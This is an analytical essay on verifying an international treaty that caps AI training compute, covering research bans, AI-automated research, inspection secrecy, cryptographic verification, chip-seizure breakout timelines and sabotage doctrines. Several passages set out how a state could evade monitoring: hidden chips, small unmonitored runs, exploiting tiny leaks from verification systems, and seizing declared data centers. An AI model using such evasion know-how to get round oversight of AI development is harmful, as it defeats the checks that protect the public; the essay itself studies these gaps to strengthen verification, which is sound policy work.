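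The growth in computing used to develop innovations is more encouraging for a regime. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued until 2028, the typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a strict cap would start to slow research. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* adds that some advances show little benefit in small experiments, so researchers need a lot of computing to develop and confirm them.

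The draft uses this need for large tests by limiting runs above 10^22 FLOP to a whitelist of approved techniques, which would start with all the major known methods. An unfamiliar method in a developer's code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research, and its inventor could not test it at scale on monitored chips. But inventors could still test it on hidden chips, or in legal runs below 10^22 FLOP, where most of Barnett's innovations began. MIRI's team has suggested extending the whitelist to all uses of monitored chips, which would mean inspecting far more ordinary work.

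The rest of the proposed fix depends on monitoring people. Parties could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors would interview researchers and track their employment, and the United States and China would place auditors in high-risk organizations. American law offers some precedent for such secrecy, having treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret by default since 1946. Scher and colleagues consider a few hundred researchers critical, among only about 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, and think these numbers are manageable. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget.

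A member of MIRI's team guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Progress of threefold a year would then fall to about 1.4-fold, the cube root of 3. This is near the 1.5-fold rate in the table, but it rests on a gut estimate, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work, so the 1.5-fold rate is best treated as a target.

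More basically, nobody has worked out exactly what the ban would cover. Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that they have no good working definition of restricted research and have not settled on a way to verify compliance. Their draft would permit research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, while restricting better ways to train general-purpose systems. But a method that makes a medical model cheaper to train may well do the same for a general-purpose one. A division of the treaty body would rule on such cases, and researchers would have a strong incentive to describe their work as medical. Scher and colleagues also expect small projects on unconventional approaches to be hard to catch, since they might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

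### When AI systems do the research

Controls on a few hundred experts depend on those experts doing the important work, which is becoming less true. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI.

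The size of the effect is uncertain. Lorica reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year and, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), no strong diminishing returns either.

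Suppose algorithmic progress sped up by the same factor. At twice the pace, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and after three years a 10^24 FLOP training run would match one that used 7×10^26 FLOP at signing, which is more than Grok 4 took. At 1.4 times the pace, it would match one that used about 10^26 FLOP. METR measured the progress of models at one company, not training efficiency, so these figures are only a rough illustration of how sensitive a threshold is to faster research.

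Scher and colleagues based their draft on the judgment that, as of August 2025, existing AI systems did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to creating superintelligence, which made inference easier to police. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July 2026 models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

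AI systems that do research would undermine most of the personnel controls. Inspectors can interview a scientist, notice that she has changed jobs or offer her asylum for reporting a secret project, but they can do none of this with a thousand copies of a model. The copies would run as inference, which is legal in declared data centers, so inspectors would have to read the models' work to find forbidden research. AI companies already screen some use of their models, for instance to catch attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that screening is. The companies' screening would not cover a released model running on an unregistered cluster.

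Chip controls would still provide some protection, because automated researchers need to run experiments just as human researchers do. A secret project with a few dozen chips could have plenty of ideas but too little computing power to test them. METR did not find a bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic has an enormous supply of chips, so that result is weak evidence of how fast automated research would go under a treaty.

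### Lowering the threshold

A regime could respond by lowering its threshold on a schedule. If efficiency triples every year, dividing the threshold by three every year keeps the permitted capability roughly constant. The MIRI draft allows such changes. The approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would help inspectors judge how fast methods were improving, but inspectors would not learn about methods that a secret project kept to itself.

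Lowering the cap makes detection much harder. The table shows how many H100-equivalents a hidden site running at 40 percent of peak speed would need to reach the cap within a year, as the cap falls to keep pace with progress.

| Years after signing | Cap starts at 10^24, 3-fold progress | Cap starts at 10^24, 1.5-fold progress | Cap starts at 10^27, 3-fold progress | Cap starts at 10^27, 1.5-fold progress |
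|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| 1 | 27 | 53 | 27,000 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 24 | 3,000 | 24,000 |
| 5 | less than 1 | 11 | 330 | 11,000 |

Searchers can find most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them. With threefold progress a year, they would need to find smaller sites within two years to enforce a cap that starts at 10^27 FLOP. Research restrictions that held progress to 1.5-fold a year would delay that point until just after the fifth year. This delay is probably the best argument for restricting research, even though it is hard to define what to restrict.

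A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP is already far below what searchers can reliably find. Lowering it would also mean lowering the 16-chip registration threshold, which would fall below one H100 after three years of threefold annual progress. Scher and colleagues expect ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued. They doubt anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

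Politics could also delay scheduled reductions in the limit. Under the draft, an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China consent to keep it. A government whose companies were doing well under the old limit might refuse. Negotiators could avoid yearly disputes by writing automatic reductions into the treaty, but they would have to guess the rate of progress in advance. Current estimates range from 2-fold to 200-fold a year.

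Daley defends a more modest use of the threshold, in an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, without capping what either may build. A very large run still needs many chips and a lot of power, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished, so each side would get some warning of the other's progress. For this purpose, the threshold need not mark the exact point at which AI becomes dangerous. But monitoring large runs would give no warning of a rival that advanced through smaller runs or heavier use of an existing model. Daley expects the parties would have to keep changing what they monitor.

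## Inspections that reveal secrets to rivals

Counting chips, re-running jobs and reading code all require a state to let a rival's inspectors in, or at least to hand over records. The access that inspectors need to confirm compliance may also reveal information that the rival could use to harm the state. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security, and argue it is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons.

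### Why access can rule out an agreement

Their argument has five premises.

1. Two rivals would both gain from a limit on arms, because an arms race or a war would cost them more.
2. Each would be tempted to cheat in secret, so the limit will hold only if monitoring is likely enough to catch a cheat.
3. If satellites and spies can't provide that assurance, the states must open themselves to inspection.
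4. Inspectors also learn other things, such as the weak points of a military base, that would help their own side in a conflict.
5. Beyond some level of openness, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state expects this and refuses.

If the access needed to deter cheating is greater than the access a state can safely give, no agreement will work.

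Coe and Vaynman also state the second premise mathematically. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ (λG − k) / S

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the surplus created by the agreement, which a cheat stands to lose. As an invented example, suppose G is five times S and k is a tenth of S. If an attempt has a 10 percent chance of success per period, monitors must catch at least a third of unfinished attempts to deter cheating. If the chance of success is 20 percent, they must catch at least 88 percent. A technology that a cheat can develop quickly therefore needs much closer inspection.

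The argument does not apply when outsiders can see compliance without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections because the ships took years to build and spies could easily see them in the dockyards. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, whom Britain refused to accept. Its ministers feared that France would discover how few military supplies Britain had and stop believing Britain's promise to protect it.

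It also fails when inspectors can check compliance without seeing much else. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept them on its own territory. The treaty of 1987 instead limited inspections to agreed sites, with permanent monitoring at only one missile factory in each country. At the Soviet factory, American negotiators proposed a sensor that would identify a banned missile on its way out without revealing the design of permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside that factory, in Votkinsk, for thirteen years, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

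In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, states could safely accept almost perfect monitoring, and an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. Other scholars put more of the blame for failed negotiations on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can block agreements only because each side refuses inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks.

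### Silos, biological laboratories and data centers

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. An agreement needs more inspection when a technology has low distinguishability, meaning that observers can't easily tell military from civilian use. Inspectors might also see more unrelated secrets when the technology is highly integrated, meaning that the armed forces and the civilian economy use it widely.

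Long-range missiles became easier to control as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space program used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had become larger and had their own launch sites. The two countries then limited their missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for this, while Vaynman and Volpe credit the change in the rockets. Both probably helped, but the change in the rockets is the more useful precedent for AI because it suggests that states can make a technology easier to inspect by building it differently.

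Biological facilities are much harder to inspect without revealing secrets. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, still has no standing body to verify compliance. Daley points out that the technology was not the only obstacle, because negotiations to create a verification system also failed over disputes about commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. But the first two disputes were largely about what inspectors might see.

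| Facility | Can outsiders tell prohibited from permitted use? | Unrelated secrets inside | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silo | yes, by satellite | few | satellites, later with some inspections |
| Nuclear fuel plant | only with inspections | few beyond the nuclear industry | international inspections |
| Biological facility | often not, even with inspections | many | no standing body |
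| AI data center | they can see a large site but not what it computes | many, though a state could move some elsewhere | none yet |

Data centers fall between silos and biological facilities. A large one is easy to recognize and depends on a few chip suppliers, whereas dangerous biological work can fit into an ordinary laboratory. But one cluster may serve commercial, scientific, intelligence and military users, and it looks the same from outside whatever it is computing. States could reduce this overlap by keeping military work in separate buildings, though that work would still need some form of verification. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

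Whether AI inspections are more like those for missiles or biological weapons also depends on the compute limit. Breaking a limit of 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, which would fill a site almost as conspicuous as a missile field. If the limit were 10^24, the 80 H100s needed could fit in an ordinary office building, so the inspection problem would be closer to that for biological weapons.

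Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail. They assume that inspectors would need to see inside the AI systems themselves, but a cap on computing power could partly avoid that need.

### What checking one training run reveals

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^25 FLOP. A company declares that it trained a model for 20 days on 10,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, for a total of 6.9×10^24 FLOP. An inspector cannot confirm this from the number of chips and the dates alone, because the same chips could have performed 1.7×10^25 FLOP at full speed and would have broken the cap if they had averaged more than 58 percent of it. To check, the inspector might ask for the four kinds of information in the table, which follows Daley's account of what monitors might seek and what they could learn.

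| Information | Why the inspector needs it | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | sets an upper limit on the computation | how quickly the state could mobilize computing power in a crisis |
| Connections between chips | shows which chips could have worked on the same run | bottlenecks, and which groups of chips could join a larger project |
| Utilization | turns the upper limit into an estimate | outages, spare capacity and how efficiently the company trains |
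| Workload | shows whether the chips did the declared job | the model's design, the training methods and any military or intelligence work |

The workload is the most sensitive item. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, warns that information about workloads could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Unlike uranium, which an inspector can't carry out of a nuclear plant, a model's weights can be copied by anyone with access to them, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

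Companies would also worry that inspectors might later work for their competitors. An inspector who understood a laboratory's methods well enough to check them would be an attractive recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal and commercial objections could stop verification short of what is technically possible.

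The United States and China would probably fear different disclosures. Outsiders know much less about who owns China's chips than about who owns American ones, so a register of chips would reveal more about China. American companies have trained most of the leading models and would have more to lose if inspectors examined their workloads. During the Cold War, the United States favored inspections partly because its society was already open, and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them.

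Reducing the inspector's report to a yes or no would protect most, but not all, of this information. Daley warns that even a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could combine the reports with satellite images and data on electricity use, hiring and publications, and keep all of this until better AI systems can extract more from it. The inspected state therefore has to consider what its rival might learn years later.

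### How doubt leads to demands for more access

Daley argues that fear of disclosure can reinforce itself. A state that fears disclosure restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Politicians and officials in the rival state use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and increases the fear. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because it can detect more violations but can also infer more secrets from the same data. Daley concludes that a better monitoring system could make an agreement harder to reach.

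The power-meter tests by Kimpson and colleagues support one step in this argument, because verifiers were less uncertain about hidden computing when they had deeper access to the declared work.

Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest historical example of the whole cycle, though Daley does not use it. Coe and Vaynman write that inspectors needed to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid his weapons programs. That office also guarded him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspectors even though it had suspended its programs by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons and demanded more access.

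The inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, which in principle could have told Washington whether Iraq was complying and nothing else. But the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. A neutral inspectorate for AI would have to convince both sides that this could not happen again.

But negotiators of the 1987 missile treaty broke this cycle by asking for less access and choosing that access more carefully. Whether negotiators of an AI agreement could do the same depends on how well they can separate evidence of compliance from everything else in a data center.

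### Separating the answer from the secret

Daley uses the term "filterability" for separating evidence of compliance from the secrets around it. A monitoring system would have to do this and also let the inspected state check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He wants technical bodies to state in advance what each instrument could reveal, then test how much leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine sources. Even a perfect system would not limit what intelligence agencies learn by other means.

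The MIRI draft, by contrast, gives American and Chinese intelligence services everything that the technical staff learn. This makes it harder for one government to hide evidence of cheating, but it also gives each side a strong reason to restrict what the technical staff can see.

The oldest partial remedy is managed access, in which the inspected state negotiates which rooms inspectors enter and what it may cover, and offers other evidence about anything it hides. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this approach to protect military and commercial secrets. In a data center, the operator could switch off screens, cover the cabling and let inspectors check the serial numbers of randomly chosen servers. Inspectors could count chips well this way but would learn little about what the chips had computed.

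Nuclear inspectors have gone further and built the filter that protects secrets into the instrument. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a detector that could tell banned SS-20 missiles from permitted SS-25s by the neutrons they emitted. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) presents an experimental warhead check that protects the design physically, with no digital parts to tamper with. Both check an object in front of the instrument, but a compute cap applies to a total that builds up over weeks or months, so an AI instrument would need a complete and accurate record of past compute use.

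Zero-knowledge proofs are the closest digital equivalent. They show that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so in principle a developer could prove that a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP without showing the model or the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step used the data and weights the developer had committed to, and combine these proofs into one certificate for the whole run.

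The proofs still take far too much computation for leading models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls them computationally prohibitive for language models with tens of billions of weights, even when the models are only answering questions. Training is much harder to prove, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Baker and colleagues noted in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the proofs available in early 2025 also did not hide a model's architecture. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) offer a method that takes less computation by combining quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional re-runs, but they tested it on models with at most 2 billion weights and designed it mainly to check scientific claims.

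Faster proofs would still leave two gaps. First, a proof about a declared run does not show that there were no other runs. Second, some computations depend on outside judgment or measurement, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier work that found limits on how efficiently anyone can check such computations, even when nothing has to stay secret. Counting operations requires no outside judgment, but deciding whether a project is medical research or forbidden AI research probably does.

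An AI system could make some of those judgments without showing the material to a human inspector. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor inside a protected part of a computer reads hidden code and answers only true-or-false questions about it. In tests, it distinguished compliant code from non-compliant code. But the answers are only as reliable as the auditor, and one version sends some of the hidden material to the company that runs the AI model. The United States and China probably wouldn't trust each other's AI companies with that material.

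Short answers can also do serious damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) shows that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm, because parties who coordinate can use a tiny leak to convey the most valuable fact. If a rival had an accomplice or a hidden flaw inside the monitoring system, a single yes or no might be enough to identify the data center that runs a country's military AI.

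Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He regards it as a demonstration of a method, and says it is still a conjecture that monitoring of advanced AI could achieve filterability against a state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The disagreement is mostly about systems that nobody has built. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from June 2026, describes a system that data centers could adopt soon. The system relies on repeating the work in a closed auditing environment and controlling what leaves it, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

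### What rivals could study together

Rivals would have to develop and test these tools together, which could itself expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines this problem for four areas of safety research. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose sensitive information, or let someone plant a hidden flaw in shared equipment. For example, training models on human feedback makes them safer but also more useful, and tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons may draw on classified knowledge.

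Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable areas for cooperation. There are Cold War precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Later, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

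Daley proposes short rounds of testing by governments, laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists to learn what each monitoring system detects and what secrets it leaks. The first rounds could use a purpose-built data center that contains no secret information. But both sides would also learn from the tests how to evade the instruments, so Daley would leave the most sensitive tests to a panel that both governments trusted and publish only the panel's conclusions and their uncertainty.

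## Seizure, attack and withdrawal when chips are gathered in a few places

Gathering a country's AI chips in a few known buildings makes them easier to inspect, and easier for other countries to destroy if they decide to. MIRI lists both benefits in the notes to Article V of its earlier draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website. MIRI considers concentration the only feasible option today, short of destroying the world's AI chips, because current chips lack the security features needed to supervise them remotely.

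The host government also has reason to seize these buildings. If it decides to leave the treaty, it already has thousands of chips powered, connected and working on its soil, and its police control the gates. The MIRI draft allows private ownership, but that would be little protection against a government that claimed an emergency.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, the United States and China move their chips into data centers that both can audit, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project expects the two countries to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. If so, the declared chips would have about 65 times the capacity of the hidden ones, and a government would gain far more computing power by seizing its own declared data centers than by keeping a secret reserve.

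### How long a breakout would take

At the usual 40 percent of peak speed, a million H100-equivalents perform 4×10^20 FLOP per second, so they complete 10^26 FLOP in about three days. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

| H100-equivalents seized | Time to 10^24 FLOP (MIRI cap) | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 weeks | 5 months | 9 to 10 months |
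| 1 million | 42 minutes | 3 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 5 million | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 3 days | 6 days |

A million is realistic, since OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. The last row is more speculative because nobody has used that many chips for one run.

Gan argues that defenders must be able to detect a breakout and respond to it in less time than the breakout takes. If a government throws inspectors out, detection is immediate, so the delay comes from the response. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council then ordered an inspection at once, the party would have another 24 hours to open the site. A million chips could perform 2×10^26 FLOP in those six days, ten times the computation used to train GPT-4.

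The draft lets governments skip these steps in an emergency. They would still have to agree on what had happened and choose between sanctions, sabotage and military force, probably within two weeks.

Withdrawal takes much longer, because the draft requires 12 months' notice. In that time, a million chips could perform about 25 training runs the size of Grok 4's. The notice period is therefore useful only because the departing state must use it to hand over or permanently disable its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under supervision. The state can still be attacked after it withdraws if it starts dangerous work. A state that wanted to leave and race ahead would have no reason to comply, but its refusal to start removing chips would at least reveal its intentions early.

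### What would slow it down

The table covers only the main training run, but developing a new frontier model also takes a lot of other computing. In 2025, OpenAI used half of its chips for research and training. Those chips could perform about 10^28 FLOP in a year, about 20 times as much as the largest known training run used. A million seized chips would need nearly ten months to do the same amount of computing.

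That figure is too high for a state that wants only a larger version of a familiar model. Much of OpenAI's research served other products or tested ideas that failed, and research jobs often use chips less efficiently than long training runs. The state would still need to do post-training and testing before it could rely on the system. A breakout with a million chips might therefore take from a few weeks to most of a year, depending on how much new research it required.

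Lost expertise would add to the delay. After several years without large training runs, teams would have scattered and fewer engineers would know how to keep such a run going. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar program could keep AI researchers from working for a government planning a breakout. But running permitted AI services at large data centers would preserve many of these skills, and AI systems that write software could replace some of the missing staff.

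Keeping surplus chips switched off would cause only a short delay, because an operator could restart them quickly. It would give a clearer warning, however, since any substantial power use would be suspicious. Storing the network equipment in another country would cause a longer delay, but the owner could not use the chips for permitted work in the meantime. Scher and colleagues estimate that a delay of a decade would require scrapping the chips and factories.

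Under Plan A, as Forethought describes it, the United States would place nearly all its data centers in Mongolia and China would place its own in Canada, putting the chips out of their owners' reach. Each country's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If either side broke the deal, its rival could stop the messages and destroy the data centers. This arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction.

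Hosting American chips in Mongolia and Chinese chips in Canada would probably make a breakout take longer than any other measure short of scrapping the chips, but it creates a new risk of theft. Mongolia borders China, and Canada borders the United States, so each country would be well placed to capture its rival's chips intact. If the American chips needed only messages from China to run, China could occupy the site and keep sending them. Scher and colleagues suggest a lock that needs approval from several parties, which would stop a captor from using the chips unless it found a way around the lock. *5 Plan A scenarios* calls the proposal to host chips abroad useful but asks whether it is plausible.

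### A response window that shrinks

Breakout also gets faster as a pause goes on. Forethought calls the chips that accumulate during a pause "dry tinder," because they could feed a very rapid burst of development when it ends. Gan models how much this would shorten the time available to respond. The model assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that a follower is six months behind a leader when both stop advancing. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. Monitors who take ten months to detect cheating would therefore be in time if the follower resumed on the first day, but not if it waited a year.

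Gan then asks when countries would pay for enough monitoring. In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out without a timely response, and 1.0 if both race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely detection reaches

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32 percent.

If monitors detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance that they do so within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Deterrence therefore requires m to be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation raises it by only 1.5, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months long. In the model, the window becomes shorter than that after 18.9 months.

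| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Response takes one month | 14.8 |
| Response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

The dates are not forecasts, because the payoffs are invented. The direction of the effect is more reliable, and it is unfavorable to Plan A, whose pause lasts five years. The standard for deterrence is also low, since at 32 percent a government that tried to break out anyway would succeed about two times in three.

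In its notes to Article VI on the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI considers a ban on all new AI chips, but only in case monitors cannot track production or prevent smuggling. Gan's model suggests a stronger reason for a ban. Growth in computing power shortens the window, so limiting the total number of chips should slow or stop that shortening.

### When the host expels the inspectors

North Korea set a precedent for withdrawal and seizure with nuclear material. It expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that only one day remained because it had given notice in 1993 and suspended it just before it took effect. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Much of the plutonium came from spent reactor fuel that inspectors had kept under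 seal at a declared site.

The legal argument over North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had little practical effect. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that many states never recognized the withdrawal and that the United States still considers North Korea in violation of the treaty. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions did not stop the program.

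The parallel with AI has several limits. North Korea took almost four years to go from expelling inspectors to testing a weapon, while a state with a million AI chips might need only weeks or months. Other governments learned of the nuclear test the same day because it shook the ground, but a state could finish an AI system in secret. The United States and China are also much larger and richer than North Korea. If either expelled inspectors, sanctions would be harder to organize, and a military strike would mean attacking a major nuclear power.

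Only North Korea has withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, out of about 190 members, which is encouraging. Great powers have a worse record of staying in arms control treaties. The United States left the treaty on missile defenses in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The MIRI draft lets a party leave if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its supreme interests, which is almost exactly the wording of the missile-defense treaty.

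Past treaties could tolerate withdrawal because rearmament was slow. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any member could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, and Japan eventually did. The others had time to start building battleships. A state that withdrew from an AI treaty could finish its training run before the other members had met to respond.

### Joining, building and leaving

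A more patient state could use membership to prepare for a breakout. MIRI's notes to Article VI describe a country that joins the treaty, builds up its own chip production and then withdraws. Membership would help it build that production, because only members may buy AI chips and chipmaking equipment. MIRI counts this access as an incentive to join.

The notes therefore give sales of chips to members a presumption of approval, because chips last only a few years, but not sales of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can keep producing chips long after its owner has withdrawn. This distinction seems right, but a few years is long compared with the breakout times above, so a member that had legally bought a million chips would not need a factory to break out.

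Building a chip industry takes years and is hard to conceal, so other members could refuse further sales or insist on joint control while they still had influence. They might, however, let the work continue for commercial reasons. The draft requires a departing state to surrender its equipment, but that comes too late to help, because the state's government would have to let foreigners take the equipment away.

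### When each side fears the other will move first

A country could also break out because it fears that its rival is about to. Suppose that the United States and China are in a military crisis and each hears that the other may be about to take over its own declared data centers. Either might move first because waiting would be dangerous if the rumor were true, but if it were false, that move would destroy an agreement that both prefer.

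Gan does not model this kind of suspicion, but his example can be used to show how its effect depends on monitoring. He gives a country a payoff of 0.6 if it waits while its rival breaks out. If monitors have a 35 percent chance of catching a breakout in time, just above the level needed for deterrence, a country does better by moving first once it thinks there is a 21 percent chance that its rival will. If monitors have a 50 percent chance, that threshold rises to 67 percent. Monitoring that is barely good enough in normal times could therefore fail to deter a breakout in a crisis, even if neither side had planned to cheat.

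Mutual threats to destroy data centers might make such a crisis worse. If each side could disable the other's chips in minutes, the one that struck first might keep its own chips and avoid retaliation. A design in which neither side could prevent retaliation would be more stable. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan explains in detail how to make chips visible and vulnerable but contains no real decision procedures. Before either government fired, the two would need an agreed way to settle what had happened.

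### Attacks on the data centers

Large data centers are difficult to protect completely. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) treats physical security, hardware supply chains, software supply chains and energy as separate parts of the problem. An attacker who cannot reach the chips may be able to interrupt the electricity or cooling they depend on. Concentration makes each successful attack more damaging, because one site could hold a large share of a country's permitted AI services. A third country or a terrorist group could also attack a site, and its owner might blame the rival power.

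The MIRI draft would make some attacks legal. If there is credible evidence of prohibited development, a party may use cyber sabotage, seize chips or bomb data centers, normally only after measures such as sanctions have failed. It must limit harm to civilians, publish its reasons and stop once the threat ends. Other parties promise not to retaliate. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes such operations as narrow and targeted, and presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict.

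No one has to approve an attack in advance. The Executive Council reviews it afterward, but the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases are weak evidence of how China or the United States would react.

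Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that sabotage could keep the peace even without a treaty, an idea they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

1. A state that gained sole control of far superior AI could threaten the survival of its rivals.
2. The rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed.
3. Large AI projects are visible and fragile enough for sabotage to work.
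4. Each state expects this, so none makes an open bid for dominance.

They thought the arrangement could be stable but would need careful maintenance. States should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make their data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. MIRI decided against requiring remote sites, partly because many data centers are already near cities and partly because it expects states could shut them down with little harm to people nearby.

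Critics of MAIM have concentrated on the third and fourth steps. Sabotage deters only if rivals can see the project, and a state that expects attacks has a reason to hide its chips, bury them or spread them out. Rivals may also disagree about when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. When a breakout takes only weeks, a state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting on weak evidence could start a war over a legal training run. Damage to a data center also delays the project only until repairs are finished, unless the attacker is willing to strike again.

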